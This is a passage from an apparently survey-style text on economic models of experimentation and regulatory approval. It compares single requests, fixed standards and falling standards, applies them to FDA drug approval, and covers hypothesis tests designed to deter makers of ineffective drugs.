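The term $c/r$ is the cost of testing forever, and the bracket in front of it removes the part he saves by stopping.

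The agent always chooses $s$, because nobody can force him to continue sampling. If the principal raises $S$, the agent needs more good news to win approval and must pay for more sampling to get there, so he gives up at a higher belief, after less bad news.

The principal's best $S$, by contrast, falls as $s$ rises. Waiting for more evidence protects her from approving a bad product, but it delays the benefit of a good one. The belief may also fall to $s$ while she waits, and the agent then drops the product even though it may be good. When he quits more readily, further testing is worth less to her, so she approves sooner.

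Neither response depends on the current belief. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the two curves cross exactly once.

In the running example, suppose the approval benefit is 0.5 and the delay from each test reduces the present value of everything later by 2%. If the principal requires five net successes, the agent quits at two net failures, whereas Wald's decision-maker quit at three. The agent then abandons good products 24% of the time instead of 12%. If the principal required only two or three net successes, the agent would quit at three net failures, and if the principal required only one, he would quit at four.

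The delay is necessary because a principal who lost nothing by waiting and paid for no tests would always ask for one more, and an agent who foresaw this would never start testing.

### One request, open-ended review or a fixed standard

Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of organising the decision:

- **A single request.** The agent can apply for approval only once, and the principal must then approve or reject for good. He applies as soon as the belief reaches her myopic threshold, because she can't credibly refuse him there.
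- **No commitment.** The principal can turn the agent down and wait for more evidence, but she can't bind herself to a standard. Each side's threshold is then its best response to the other's.
- **A fixed standard.** The principal announces an approval threshold before testing begins and keeps to it. She chooses it knowing how the agent will respond.

The table shows the outcomes in the running example at two test prices, with an approval benefit of 0.5 and the 2% discount. The joint optimum is what Wald's decision-maker would do if she received both sides' payoffs and paid for the tests.

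| Test price | Rule | Approval at | Agent quits at | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Single request | +1 | −4 | 0.271 | 0 | 0.271 |
| 0.01 | No commitment | +5 | −2 | 0.045 | 0.189 | 0.234 |
| 0.01 | Fixed standard | +3 | −3 | 0.098 | 0.194 | 0.291 |
| 0.01 | Joint optimum | +2 | −4 | | | 0.298 |
| 0.03 | Single request | +1 | −2 | 0.218 | 0 | 0.218 |
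| 0.03 | No commitment | no testing | no testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | Fixed standard | +2 | −2 | 0.083 | 0.124 | 0.207 |
| 0.03 | Joint optimum | +1 | −2 | | | 0.218 |

#### Why commitment makes the principal more lenient

At the lower test price, a principal who gains the power to commit reduces her standard from five net successes to three. This would lower her payoff by 0.017 if the agent still quit at two net failures. But because approval is now easier to reach, he doesn't quit until three net failures, and the good products he no longer abandons add 0.022 to her payoff.

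In the continuous model, the argument holds for any small reduction in the approval threshold. Without commitment, the principal has already chosen the best approval threshold for the agent's quitting threshold, so lowering it slightly barely reduces her payoff. She gains more from the agent testing longer, because he was quitting too early for her and she doesn't pay for the tests. The agent gains too, since approval is easier. Both sides therefore do better with a fixed standard than without commitment.

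The principal needs to commit to her promise of approval because she will later regret it. When the agent arrives with three net successes, approving is worth 0.60 to her, while holding out for five would be worth 0.66.

The best fixed standard also depends on the prior. For a product that initially looks poor, it is close to the myopic threshold, because the agent needs encouragement to test at all. For a more promising product, it rises towards the standard the principal would apply without commitment. Henry and Ottaviani consider only standards that stay fixed during testing, but a principal can do better by lowering the standard after bad news.

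### Why the ranking reverses when testing is expensive

If testing is free and nobody discounts the future, the principal should control the decision. Under a single request, every good product passes, but so do too many bad ones. A principal who can wait for more evidence learns the truth, and so approves all the good products and none of the bad ones.

Testing costs create two problems that a powerful principal makes worse. The agent gives up too early under all three rules because he ignores what a good approval is worth to the principal, and a stricter standard discourages him further. The principal ignores the agent's testing costs and his benefit from approval, so she may demand more evidence than is worth collecting. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the single request gives the highest total payoff when testing costs are high enough. If the future is discounted heavily enough, this holds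 whatever the testing cost.

In the example, the fixed standard has the higher total at a price of 0.01, with 0.291 against 0.271 for the single request. At 0.03 the ranking reverses, and the single request reaches the joint optimum of 0.218 while the fixed standard yields 0.207. Without commitment, the principal would require four net successes, and the agent wouldn't run the first test.

The result depends on giving the agent's profit the same weight as the principal's gain. Under a single request, the principal gains nothing at either price, and the agent receives all of the combined gain. Anyone who thinks a drug regulator should care only about patients will therefore prefer the fixed standard, however much tests cost. The theorem is a reason to weaken the regulator only for someone who also values the company's profit, perhaps because it pays for future research.

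### When the principal pays a price after approval

Patients pay for the drugs they use, so part of the company's benefit from approval comes from them. Henry and Ottaviani add a price $P$ that the principal pays the agent on approval. The price only transfers money between them, so it does not change the jointly best thresholds. But it makes the agent more eager to test and the principal more reluctant to approve.

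A high enough price can correct the single request. Suppose the price is the agent's only benefit in the running example, and leave discounting aside. The principal gains $1-P$ from a good product and loses $1+P$ from a bad one, so her myopic threshold is $(1+P)/2$. At a price of 15/17, or about 0.88, the threshold is 16/17, the belief at five net successes. She breaks even at that belief, so the agent, who pays for all the tests, receives the entire value of the decision. He therefore quits at three net failures, as Wald's decision-maker does, and keeps the full 0.179. Henry and Ottaviani find that above some price the single request is better for the two sides together than the fixed standard, and below that price it is worse.

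This assumes that the price is set before testing starts. They think this fits drugs, because the agencies that approve drugs typically don't set their prices. If the agent named the price when he applied for approval, he would charge the principal everything the product was then worth to her, and testing would be efficient under all three rules. If the principal named the price then, she would offer as little as possible, and the agent, expecting this, would never begin testing.

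The principal in these comparisons cares only about patients. A regulator who also counts the company's profit can do worse under a single request, because she is easier to satisfy. At a price of 0.5, she still approves at even odds, since the payment cancels out for society. The agent runs four tests on average to reach that point, at a cost to society of 0.04, and the resulting approvals are worth nothing. If she leaves the decision to patients, they don't buy until the belief reaches 3/4, which takes three net successes, and society gains 0.152.

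Once this regulator can commit, she should make the decision herself, but she won't always be lenient. If the price is high, companies test unpromising products for longer than is worthwhile, and she sets a stricter standard than she would without commitment. For a product with a very low prior, she sets the standard so high that testing never starts. A principal who cares only about patients and doesn't pay for tests has no reason to prevent testing.

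### Three American drug laws

Henry and Ottaviani use the model to interpret the history of American drug approval. In their account, the rules of the early twentieth century resemble the single request, the 1938 law gave the regulator the power to ask for more evidence, and the 1962 law let it commit to a standard.

The early period fits in one respect. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a council that evaluated drugs for manufacturers who paid a fee. The council could withhold its seal, which manufacturers needed to advertise in the association's journal, but it had no authority to demand clinical studies. Patients and doctors then decided based on whatever evidence there was.

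The assumption that results were public and reliable fits much worse. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that the council and the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 made companies' information verifiable. But the act dealt with adulteration and labelling, and in 1911 the Supreme Court read it as covering false statements about a drug's ingredients, not about what it cured, as Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. Congress then banned curative claims made with intent to defraud, which was hard to prove. In the 1930s the maker of Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy, defended himself in court with letters from grateful customers. Officials lost the case even though they matched the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes.

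As in the no-commitment rule, the 1938 law let the FDA delay a drug by asking the company for more safety data. But Junod explains that the law didn't require formal approval. If the FDA hadn't responded within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug. In the model, the principal can wait indefinitely, and her silence never counts as approval. In an earlier draft, from 2014, Henry and Ottaviani wrote that the law gave the FDA little power to require further research.

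After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, the U.S. Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which banned the sale of any new drug without an approved application. The amendments also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. This commits the regulator to a kind of evidence more than to an amount. The 2014 draft notes that Congress could have chosen a stronger phrase, such as "evidence beyond any reasonable doubt".

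Approval became harder in 1962, when companies had to start proving effectiveness as well as safety. It should have become easier if commitment simply made a patient-minded regulator more lenient. The FDA later judged about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective, but that figure doesn't show how a regulator without commitment sets her standard, because the earlier law didn't require evidence that drugs worked.

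The regulator who counts testing costs is a better match. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* describes the 1962 rules, which require a company to submit its animal studies and other preclinical results and wait 30 days before testing a drug on people. Henry and Ottaviani interpret this as a chance to block research on products with a poor prior. Of 1,410 applications to begin human testing in 2013, the FDA put 8.9% on hold and eventually let about half of those proceed. But the requirement also protects volunteers from dangerous drugs, a purpose the model does not include.

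### What the results assume

A lenient commitment helps the principal only if the agent would otherwise give up too early, and whether he would depends on the payoffs. In the 2014 draft, both bear a cost while research continues, and both lose if a bad product reaches the market, though the agent loses less. The principal can end the research by approving the product but not by refusing it, so an agent who persists too long can leave her worse off than if she had rejected it at the start. She may therefore commit to a standard high enough to stop him from testing at all. This cannot happen in the published model, where the agent's benefit from approval is fixed and the principal has no testing costs. Real companies face lawsuits and damage to their reputation, so their benefit is not entirely fixed.

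Whether the results are public matters little if the agent can't forge them and the principal knows how much he has tested. If he has run ten tests and shows her seven results, she can assume that the other three were failures, so he may as well show her everything. Brocas and Carrillo, Kamenica and Gentzkow, and Henry and Ottaviani all obtain the same outcomes as with public results in versions of their models where the agent sees the results first and can hide but not falsify them.

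Forgery need not hurt the principal either if the expected penalty for it is large enough. In the 2014 draft, the agent can overstate the evidence but expects a penalty if the product proves bad, and the penalty grows with the size of the lie. He always exaggerates, but the principal can work out by how much and corrects for it. The expected penalty also discourages him from testing. In that draft he would otherwise test too much, so she gains and would not want to make the penalty infinite. With the published payoffs he tests too little, so discouraging him further would hurt her.

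The restriction to two states is harder to relax. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow any finite number of states, and an agent can still profit from choosing what the principal learns. But Henry and Ottaviani's thresholds summarise all the evidence by the probability that the product is good. A drug may work slightly, well or only for some patients, and two trials may leave it equally likely to be worth approving but differ in how much another test would reveal. An agent would then quit at different beliefs depending on the evidence behind them. Henry and Ottaviani leave richer sets of states to future work and prove their ranking of the three rules only for a product that is either good or bad.

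## Approval standards that move with the evidence, 2016 to 2022

A principal who fixes her standard before testing begins can't use what she learns during testing, including how close the agent is to giving up. Even if she can't pay the agent, she can change the rules as results arrive. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies such rules for an agent who wants to keep experimenting for too long, such as a manager attached to a project.

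As in the financing models, the project is good or bad, only a good one ever succeeds, and everyone sees a success. The agent divides a resource between this project and a safe task. His prior belief that the project is good is his private type. Let $\eta$ be a player's net gain from a good project, divided by what the safe task would have earned. If successes arrive at rate $\lambda$ and the discount rate is $r$, that player would give up when the belief falls to

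$$p^*=\frac{r}{r+(\lambda+r)\eta}.$$

The agent has the higher $\eta$, so he gives up at a lower belief than the principal. With $\lambda=0.4$ and $r=0.1$ per year, an agent with $\eta=1.8$ gives up at 0.10 and a principal with $\eta=0.6$ gives up at 0.25. If the principal asked for the agent's prior and applied her own cut-off to it, he would overstate it.

Guo finds that, under a condition on how the agent's possible priors are distributed, the best rule is a deadline. The agent may stop earlier if he likes, but he must stop at the deadline if he has had no success. If his prior is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.75, the deadline is 2.75 years, the time an agent with a prior of 0.25 would choose for himself. The agents who would go on longer have priors averaging 0.5, and the principal would also choose 2.75 years at a prior of 0.5. An agent who starts at 0.2 experiments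 for two years on a project the principal would never have begun, while one who starts at 0.75 has to stop at half the 5.5 years she would have allowed him.

Guo shows that a rule for experimenting, even one that depends on the whole history of successes, affects payoffs only through two numbers: the discounted resources it devotes to the project if the project is good, and the discounted resources it devotes if the project is bad. Choosing a rule over time therefore reduces to choosing a point in a two-dimensional region. If a bad project can also succeed occasionally, each success extends the deadline but does not remove it.

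The principal doesn't need commitment here, because she still wants to enforce the deadline when it arrives. If she could pay, she might pay pessimistic agents not to experiment, since their experiments are worth least to her. Guo briefly considers payments to an agent with limited liability.

### When the agent can leave at any time

A drug company can abandon a trial at any time, and it usually does so sooner than the regulator would like. McClellan models this problem with the company as the agent and the regulator as the principal. Results are public and arrive continuously. The evidence $X_t$ drifts upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad, and the log odds that the product is good rise in proportion to $X_t$. Testing costs the agent more than it costs the principal. Approving a good product is worth 1 to each of them, while approving a bad one hurts the principal and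 hurts the agent less, if at all. The principal can commit to any rule for approving and rejecting, but she cannot pay the agent or make him continue testing.

The rule therefore has to keep him willing to continue after every possible history. If he could leave only before the first test, a fixed standard would be best, and she would set it low enough to attract him. A fixed standard is wasteful because he can also leave later. When he is about to quit, rejection gives both sides nothing. If she relaxes the standard at that moment, he has a better chance of approval, and she gets more tests that she doesn't pay for.

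Take the running example with an approval benefit of 0.5, tests that cost the agent 0.01 each, and no discounting. Against a standard of five net successes he quits at two net failures, where the belief is 1/9. The probability of approval is

$$\frac{1/3-1/9}{16/17-1/9}=\frac{34}{127}\approx 0.268,$$

and an approval is worth 15/17 to the principal, so she expects 0.236.

In the other 73% of cases he reaches two net failures. Suppose she now lowers the standard to three net successes, where the belief is 4/5 and approval is worth 0.6. Continuing at the old standard would have cost him 0.006 on average, but at the new one he gains 0.004, so he goes on until three net failures, at a belief of 1/17. From two net failures, the probability that he reaches the new standard is

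$$\frac{1/9-1/17}{4/5-1/17}=\frac{40}{567}\approx 0.071.$$

Her expected value rises to 0.236 + 0.732 × 0.071 × 0.6 ≈ 0.267.

If waiting does not reduce her payoff, the principal does better with a fixed standard of eight than with five. Eight is the highest standard that still keeps the agent testing until two net failures, but it gives her a payoff of only 0.248. The same concession at two net failures raises that payoff to 0.280.

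The principal shouldn't lower the standard earlier, because a more hopeful agent will keep testing under a much higher one. For each score, the table gives the highest fixed standard that would persuade him to run another test.

| Score | Belief | Highest standard he accepts | Bad products among approvals at that standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | +13 | 1 in 4,097 |
| −1 | 1/5 | +8 | 1 in 129 |
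| −2 | 1/9 | +3 | 1 in 5 |
| −3 | 1/17 | +1 | 1 in 2 |

At three net failures, only approval at even odds would keep him, and such an approval is worth nothing to her.

### The optimal rule

McClellan's first theorem gives the best of all possible rules. It depends on two numbers, the current evidence $X_t$ and the lowest level the evidence has reached so far, $M_t$. Write $b^*(B)$ for the point at which the agent would quit against a fixed standard $B$, and $\bar B(m)$ for the highest fixed standard against which he would quit exactly at $m$. The principal approves as soon as $X_t$ reaches

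$$B(M_t)=\begin{cases}B_1 & \text{if } M_t>b^*(B_1),\\[2pt] \bar B(M_t) & \text{if } M_t\le b^*(B_1).\end{cases}$$

The approval standard starts at $B_1$ and stays there until the agent is about to quit. After that, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the principal lowers the standard just enough to keep him testing. She doesn't raise it again if the evidence recovers. At a fixed lower limit, further concessions would hurt her more than the extra testing would help, so she lets him quit.

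Each concession leaves the agent exactly indifferent between staying and quitting, so he gains nothing from expecting another and will not accept a stricter standard today because of it. The principal can therefore calculate each new standard as if it were going to last. In the example, however, the score moves in whole steps, so the agent gains slightly from the concession.

McClellan finds that the principal does better to change the standard as little and as late as possible than to keep the agent from quitting with a large cut that she later reverses. The agent's best time to quit is always when the evidence for approval reaches a new low, so that is when she has to lower the standard.

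#### How the proof works

The agent can plan to quit in infinitely many ways, such as on a set date or after a particular pattern of results, and the principal's rule has to account for all of them. The usual technique is to track what the agent expects to earn. Here the principal would also have to track the belief, which leads to an equation that is hard to analyse.

McClellan instead guesses that the only plans that matter are threshold quitting rules, under which the agent leaves the first time the evidence falls to some level. At first he allows only a finite list of levels. Ignoring every other plan cannot make the principal's problem harder, so its solution is at least as good for her as the true one. Between two levels where the agent is tempted to leave, she faces an ordinary stopping problem like Wald's, and her best standard is constant. At each such level the agent is indifferent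 between leaving and staying, whatever happened earlier, so the problem starts over. McClellan then makes the list of levels finer and checks that the resulting rule also deters the plans he had ignored.

The guess holds for the best rule, which is the only one it has to hold for, but it would fail for many others. For example, if the principal waited until a fixed date and then approved only if the evidence was good enough, the agent's quitting point would rise as the date approached. *Supplement to "Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms"* (McClellan, 2022) supplies the missing technical steps, including a proof that, for any quitting point, the agent never prefers a stricter standard than the principal does.

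### Late approvals and second trials

Under a falling standard, unlike under Wald's rule, slow approvals are more likely to be mistakes than quick ones. In the example, products approved at five net successes take 11 tests on average, and one in 17 is bad. Those approved at three, after the concession, take 15 tests on average, and one in five is bad. They make up about a sixth of all approvals. One could look for this pattern in records of approval times, although a regulator who was simply growing impatient would also produce it.

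McClellan sees the falling standard in how regulators treat failed trials. A single decision-maker in Wald's position would run one trial and drop the product if it failed, yet companies often run another trial after a failure and win approval. In the example, an agent who starts again at two net failures and must reach three net successes needs a net gain of five, the same as in the first trial. A regulator who judges a second trial by the same standard as the first has therefore lowered the standard for the evidence as a whole.

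His other illustration fits the model less well. In 2018, after many Alzheimer's drugs had failed, the FDA proposed to drop one of its criteria for a successful trial, partly to encourage companies to keep trying. Different companies had made those drugs, whereas the model follows a single product. McClellan mentions that an earlier version of his paper had two agents whose products are likely to be good or bad together. In that version, if the prospects are poor enough, the principal sets a lower standard for the second agent after rejecting the first.

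McClellan also proves that the optimal thresholds under his flexible rule, expressed as beliefs, are the same for every prior. Wald's solution has this property too, but Henry and Ottaviani's best fixed standard does not. A principal who can adjust the standard later no longer has to plan in advance for the agent's discouragement.

#### Keeping the promise

If the agent recovers from two net failures to three net successes, the principal will be tempted to take back the concession, just as she would regret a lenient fixed standard. The rule therefore appears to work only if she can commit to it.

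McClellan shows that, even without commitment, there is an equilibrium with the same outcome as the optimal rule. Play in this equilibrium depends on history, so if the principal refuses an approval she promised, the agent may expect her to break the next promise too, and leave. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the players respond only to the current belief, so a past promise does not affect what they do. But even when history can matter, nothing guarantees that the two sides will settle on an equilibrium that keeps the promise.

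#### What a payment would add

The principal could use money to keep the agent without lowering the standard. When he is about to quit at two net failures, she could hold the standard at five and refund 18% of the price of each further test. The refunds would cost her 0.006 on average. Her expected payoff from that point on would be 0.046 after refunds, compared with 0.042 if she lowered the standard to three. The gain is small because lowering the standard would reduce her payoff only slightly, but refunds would also keep late approvals as reliable as early ones.

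### A fast track for the confident

In the second half of McClellan's paper, the agent has private information. Laboratory work before testing has left him with either a high or a low belief in his product, and the principal asks him which it is. If she sets an easier standard for a confident agent, a doubtful agent will claim to be confident.

When the high belief is high enough, the best menu gives the doubtful agent the falling standard described above. The confident agent's rule can take a different form:

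- He starts with a low approval standard and a failure threshold, and stays on this fast track until the evidence reaches one or the other.
- If the evidence falls to the failure threshold, the standard jumps up, to a level at which a doubtful agent who had lied would quit.
- Further bad results bring the standard down again, but only as fast as they discourage the liar.
- Once it reaches the level the principal would want for an honest agent, it stays there until he too is about to quit, and then falls to keep him.

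Confident and doubtful agents see the same evidence but expect different results. Suppose the confident agent starts from odds of 8 to 1 and the doubtful one from odds of 1 to 4, and the fast track approves at two net successes and fails at one net failure. The confident agent expects to fail 48% of the time, and the doubtful one 77%. A penalty imposed after failure is therefore a larger expected burden for a doubtful agent who claims to be confident. By postponing the penalty until failure, the principal uses the test results to tell the two apart.

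At one net failure, the liar's odds are 1 to 8. By the earlier table, he will continue only if he needs a net gain of five or less, so the principal makes him quit by raising the standard from two net successes to five, which requires a net gain of six. The honest agent, still at odds of 4 to 1, continues. After one more failure, the liar's odds are 1 to 16, and a standard of three is enough to keep him out. These numbers illustrate how the jump works, but they are not the best menu. That also depends on how common each type is and what the doubtful agent gets for telling the truth.

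Rejecting everyone who fails the fast track would not punish the liar any more than this does, since he can always quit and get nothing. The principal would only lose the honest agent's later tests.

Even with the menu, the principal may have to approve a doubtful agent's product at beliefs where she expects a loss, to make honesty worthwhile for him, and this does require commitment. The confident agent also doesn't always start with a lower standard. A doubtful agent may need a low standard before he will test at all, and for some parameter values the confident agent's standard is higher throughout. McClellan proves that the confident agent's initial standard is no higher than the doubtful agent's if even the doubtful agent's prior belief is above the myopic threshold.

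McClellan compares this menu with the FDA's expedited programmes, which began in 1988, and its Accelerated Approval programme, which began in 1992. Companies apply before clinical trials start, the FDA requires lighter evidence, and it can remove a drug from the programme if the results disappoint. These programmes closely resemble the menu in form, but a drug qualifies because it treats a serious condition that lacks a good treatment, not because its maker is confident. McClellan's argument therefore supports extending such programmes to other drugs better than it explains why they exist.

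Private information also changes who should pay for trials. A higher test price always hurts the principal when the agent knows no more than she does, because he quits sooner, but it may help her when he has private information, since a doubtful agent is less willing to pay for tests he expects to fail. McClellan also finds that the principal prefers an agent who knows whether the product is good to one who knows only the prior. She can offer the same rule to either agent, and an informed agent with a bad product will give up earlier than an uninformed one.

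If the principal could use money, she could replace the jump with a fine. Suppose she pays everyone on the fast track 0.048 at the start and charges 0.1 to anyone who leaves it without approval. On average, the confident agent breaks even and the doubtful one loses 0.03, and neither faces an unnecessarily strict standard. But an agent with limited liability could not pay the fine.

### The right to interrupt

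In McClellan's model, the agent has only one kind of test. In *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information*, Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2023) let the agent choose what to look for, and find that a principal can be worse off if she keeps the right to stop him.

The state is A or B, and the decision should match it. The agent can search for proof of A or for proof of B, and the principal observes both the search and its results. The longer a search for proof of A finds nothing, the less likely A becomes. Both sides want the right decision, but the agent leans towards the one that suits A. The principal either hands over the decision completely or keeps the right to step in and decide at any time.

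Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. The agent gets an extra 0.2 whenever the decision is for A, and the principal gets an extra 0.2 whenever it is for B. The discount rate equals the rate at which a search finds proof when it exists. As a rough rule, an agent left alone searches for proof of whichever state he thinks less likely, because only that proof would change the decision. When he puts the probability of A below about 0.44, he looks for proof of A, and he gives up and decides for B if the probability falls to 0.24. The principal would have stopped him at 0.32.

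If they start at a belief of 0.35, the principal's right to interrupt raises her expected payoff from 0.474 to 0.509 by preventing a long, fruitless search. At a starting belief of 0.42, the same right lowers her expected payoff from 0.409 to 0.385. The agent knows that she will cut short a search for proof of A, so he looks for proof of B instead, and she would rather let him do that than decide at once.

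Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova prove that this can happen only when the two sides' preferences are close. If the agent is more biased, then at the beliefs in question the principal would rather decide immediately than let him search for proof of B. Her threat then doesn't change what he looks for, and she always does better by keeping it. Their theorem covers a middle range of discount rates, where agents search for evidence against the more likely state.

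They rule out payments, but in the example a payment could benefit both sides. At 0.42, searching for proof of A on the principal's terms would leave the agent 0.026 worse off than searching for proof of B, and the principal 0.047 better off. She can see which search he is conducting, so she could pay him to search for proof of A.

### When the principal has only the agent's word

All these rules rely on public results. *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) examines what the principal can do without payments if only the agent sees the results. The agent learns for free until the principal invests in a project. At a random time he receives proof that the project is good or proof that it is bad. Proof that it is good tends to come sooner, so the project looks worse the longer he goes without proof. Both gain from a good project and lose from a bad one, but the agent has relatively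 more to gain. He would invest at once, whereas the principal would wait for proof.

If she invested as soon as he reported good news, he would report it immediately. She has to make him wait after a good report, although both sides would then prefer to go ahead. The waiting time must also shrink as the report comes later. Let $\tau(t)$ be the date on which she invests after a good report at date $t$, let $p_t$ be the belief if no proof has arrived, and let $W$ be the agent's gain from a good project when a bad one costs him 1. If bad news arrives at rate $\lambda_0$, he is willing to hold back a false report for another moment when

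$$(1-p_t)\,\lambda_0 \;=\; r\,\tau'(t)\,\bigl(p_tW-(1-p_t)\bigr).$$

The left side is the benefit of waiting, which is the chance of learning in time that the project is bad. The right side is the loss from waiting, which is the further delay $\tau'(t)$ to an investment he already expects to profit from. He is too impatient to accept a full day's delay in return for a day's learning, so $\tau'(t)$ must be less than one.

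For example, let the prior be 1/2, $W=20$, and the discount rate 0.1 per year. Proof arrives at a rate of 1 per year if the project is good and 0.8 if it is bad. Suppose the principal will invest after two years even if the agent has reported nothing. The principal then waits 0.95 years before acting on a good report made at the start, waits 0.42 years before acting on one made after a year, and acts immediately on one made at the deadline.

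Because of the deadline, she sometimes invests without proof. If she never did so, the agent would have to be willing to learn for longer, and she would have to wait longer before acting on any early report. In the example, she would wait 1.23 years to act on a good report made at the start. After about three years of silence, the agent would also prefer to wait for proof, and she could act on his reports immediately. Escobar and Zhang prove that the best contract always has either a deadline before the agent's interests align with hers or no deadline at all.

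Whether the principal should set a deadline depends on how much a good project gains her relative to what a bad one loses. If the gain is three times the loss, having no deadline is worth 1.26 to her and the two-year deadline 1.23. If the gain is eight times the loss, the deadline is better, worth 3.41 against 3.36 without one. Escobar and Zhang conclude that the FDA should have long reviews because a harmful drug does great damage, while a company's board considering a takeover that it could partly undo should set a deadline.

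If the agent could pay the principal, payments would remove the delays. She could charge him for investing, so that he would no longer be impatient to invest, and collect the value of the project as a fee at the start. In Escobar and Zhang's 2019 draft of *Delegating Learning*, such transfers solve the problem of private learning and give her the whole surplus. Under limited liability, she can pay him but not charge him, and a reward for good news would make him even more eager to invent it. The published paper finds that she should never pay such a reward.

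The 2019 draft also makes learning costly and lets the agent shirk. If the cost is small, delays and a deadline still persuade him to learn and tell the truth, because he wants to avoid investing in a bad project. The contract fails without that motive, and the draft notes that the principal can't extract any usable information when the two sides would disagree even after learning the truth. A company that profits from approval whether or not its drug works is in this position, so a long review would not make it honest. The regulator must either see the evidence herself or make bad products unprofitable to submit.

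## Rules that make testing unprofitable for ineffective products, 2016 onwards

A company can run a trial of a drug that it knows to be useless and hope for a lucky result. Tetenov (2016) asked how strict the approval test must be to make this a losing bet. Suppose a trial costs the agent $C$, approval is worth $R$ to him, and a useless product passes with probability $\alpha$. A null agent, meaning one whose product fails the principal's standard, expects to make $\alpha R-C$. If he knows that his product is bad, he stays out when

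$$\alpha\le\frac{C}{R}.$$

A principal can set this rule knowing only the cost of a trial and the value of approval, without the prior belief about the product that principals in earlier models needed.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion. If the test passes 5% of useless drugs, an agent with a useless drug expects to receive $50 million, for a profit of $40 million. If useless drugs also outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1 and the test passes 80% of effective drugs, 56% of the approved drugs are useless. An agent with a useless drug would break even if the test passed only 1% of useless drugs. The 5% test works well when approval is worth only $100 million, because that agent then expects to lose $5 million.

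### Which drugs the tests protect

Bates and colleagues apply this calculation to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The last column follows from their figures.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit at which testing a placebo breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
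| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The two-trial rule deters null agents for all but the most profitable drugs. The loosest rule fails to deter them even for drugs with ordinary profits. That rule is laxer than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers who refuse to pay, all of which make an ineffective drug less profitable.

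The share of useless drugs a test can pass while still deterring null agents depends heavily on what counts as the cost. Tetenov concluded that for an average drug this share could be as high as 15%. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* finds that the customary 5% is about right for drugs with typical revenues. In its model, the agent also chooses the size of the trial, paying a fixed cost plus a price per patient. A product exactly as good as the existing treatment passes with probability $\alpha$ whatever the trial's size, and a worse product is less likely to pass a larger trial. A null agent therefore runs the smallest trial allowed, and $C$ is the cost of that trial. A minimum trial size therefore helps deter him, as well as giving the principal more evidence.

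For cancer drugs, the paper uses a fixed cost of $648 million, which puts the break-even level at 5% for a drug with lifetime revenue of about $13 billion. But this cost includes research and development, which a company can't recover if it has already spent the money when it discovers its drug is useless. Such a company compares only the cost of the trial with the possible revenue. If the trial costs $50 million, the break-even level for the same drug is 0.4%.

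*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* also proves that the principal should never set the significance level below break-even. Makers of ineffective products don't enter trials below that level, so relaxing the test up to it lets more good products through without adding false approvals. The failure rate among good products that enter trials can still rise, because the easier test attracts products only slightly better than the existing treatment, and their makers run small trials that often fail. A regulator who looked only at failed trials might conclude that the easier test was worse at recognising good products.

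### Agents who only suspect that their product is bad

The proof assumes that agents know the quality of their products, which companies seldom do. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, study an agent who knows only the probability $q$ that his product is bad. If he cares only about his average profit, he enters when his overall chance of approval is at least $C/R$. The share of his approvals that are false is therefore

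$$\frac{q\alpha}{P(\text{approval})}\;\le\; q\,\alpha\,\frac{R}{C}.$$

In the earlier example, the trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion. If the test is set at 0.5%, half the break-even level, an agent who knows his product is bad expects to lose $5 million. But if a good product passes 80% of the time, an agent who thinks his product has a 0.6% chance of being good breaks even. If every entrant were like him, half the approvals would go to bad products. To keep that share below 5%, the principal would need a level of about 0.05% and a trial large enough to still pass 80% of good products.

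The agent's risk aversion helps the principal, but she can't count on it when the agent is a large company. Suppose the agent values wealth by its logarithm, so that losing half his money hurts as much as doubling it would please him. If he has $20 million, he needs a 15% chance of approval before he will spend half of it on a trial, and at most 2.7% of his approvals are then false. A company with $10 billion needs only a 1.05% chance to run the same trial, and up to 47% of its approvals can be false.

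Shi and colleagues prove that their bound on false approvals is the best possible, since some belief $q$ always attains it. The actual share of approvals that are false can jump when a small change in the test attracts a new group of agents. In one of their examples, a trial costs 10 and approval pays 25. One agent in ten believes his product has a 30% chance of being bad, and the rest believe theirs have an 80% chance. This larger group enters once the test's significance level passes about 32%, and the share of approvals that are false then jumps from 16% to 58%.

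A single test is also a poor fit for such a mixed group. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* shows how to offer different tests at different prices so that each agent chooses the test the principal would have picked for that agent. Suppose approval always pays 100. A test that passes 1% of bad products and 56% of good ones costs 22 to enter, and a test that passes 5% of bad products and 80% of good ones costs 40.

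| Agent's belief that his product is bad | Profit from the 1% test | Profit from the 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| 60% | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| 100% | −21.0 | −35.0 |

The confident agent chooses the looser test, and 1.5% of his approvals are false. The doubtful agent chooses the stricter test, and 2.6% of his approvals are false, compared with 8.6% if he had used the looser one.

As with a scoring rule, each contract corresponds to a tangent to a convex curve. Separating the agents can cost the principal almost nothing compared with offering everyone the same contract, because the confident agent's extra profit can come mostly from a better chance of approval instead of from the principal's money. But the principal has to control the entry charge and the reward as well as the test. If the reward is fixed, at most one menu separates the agents, and for some tests and beliefs none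 does.

### Rewards that depend on the data

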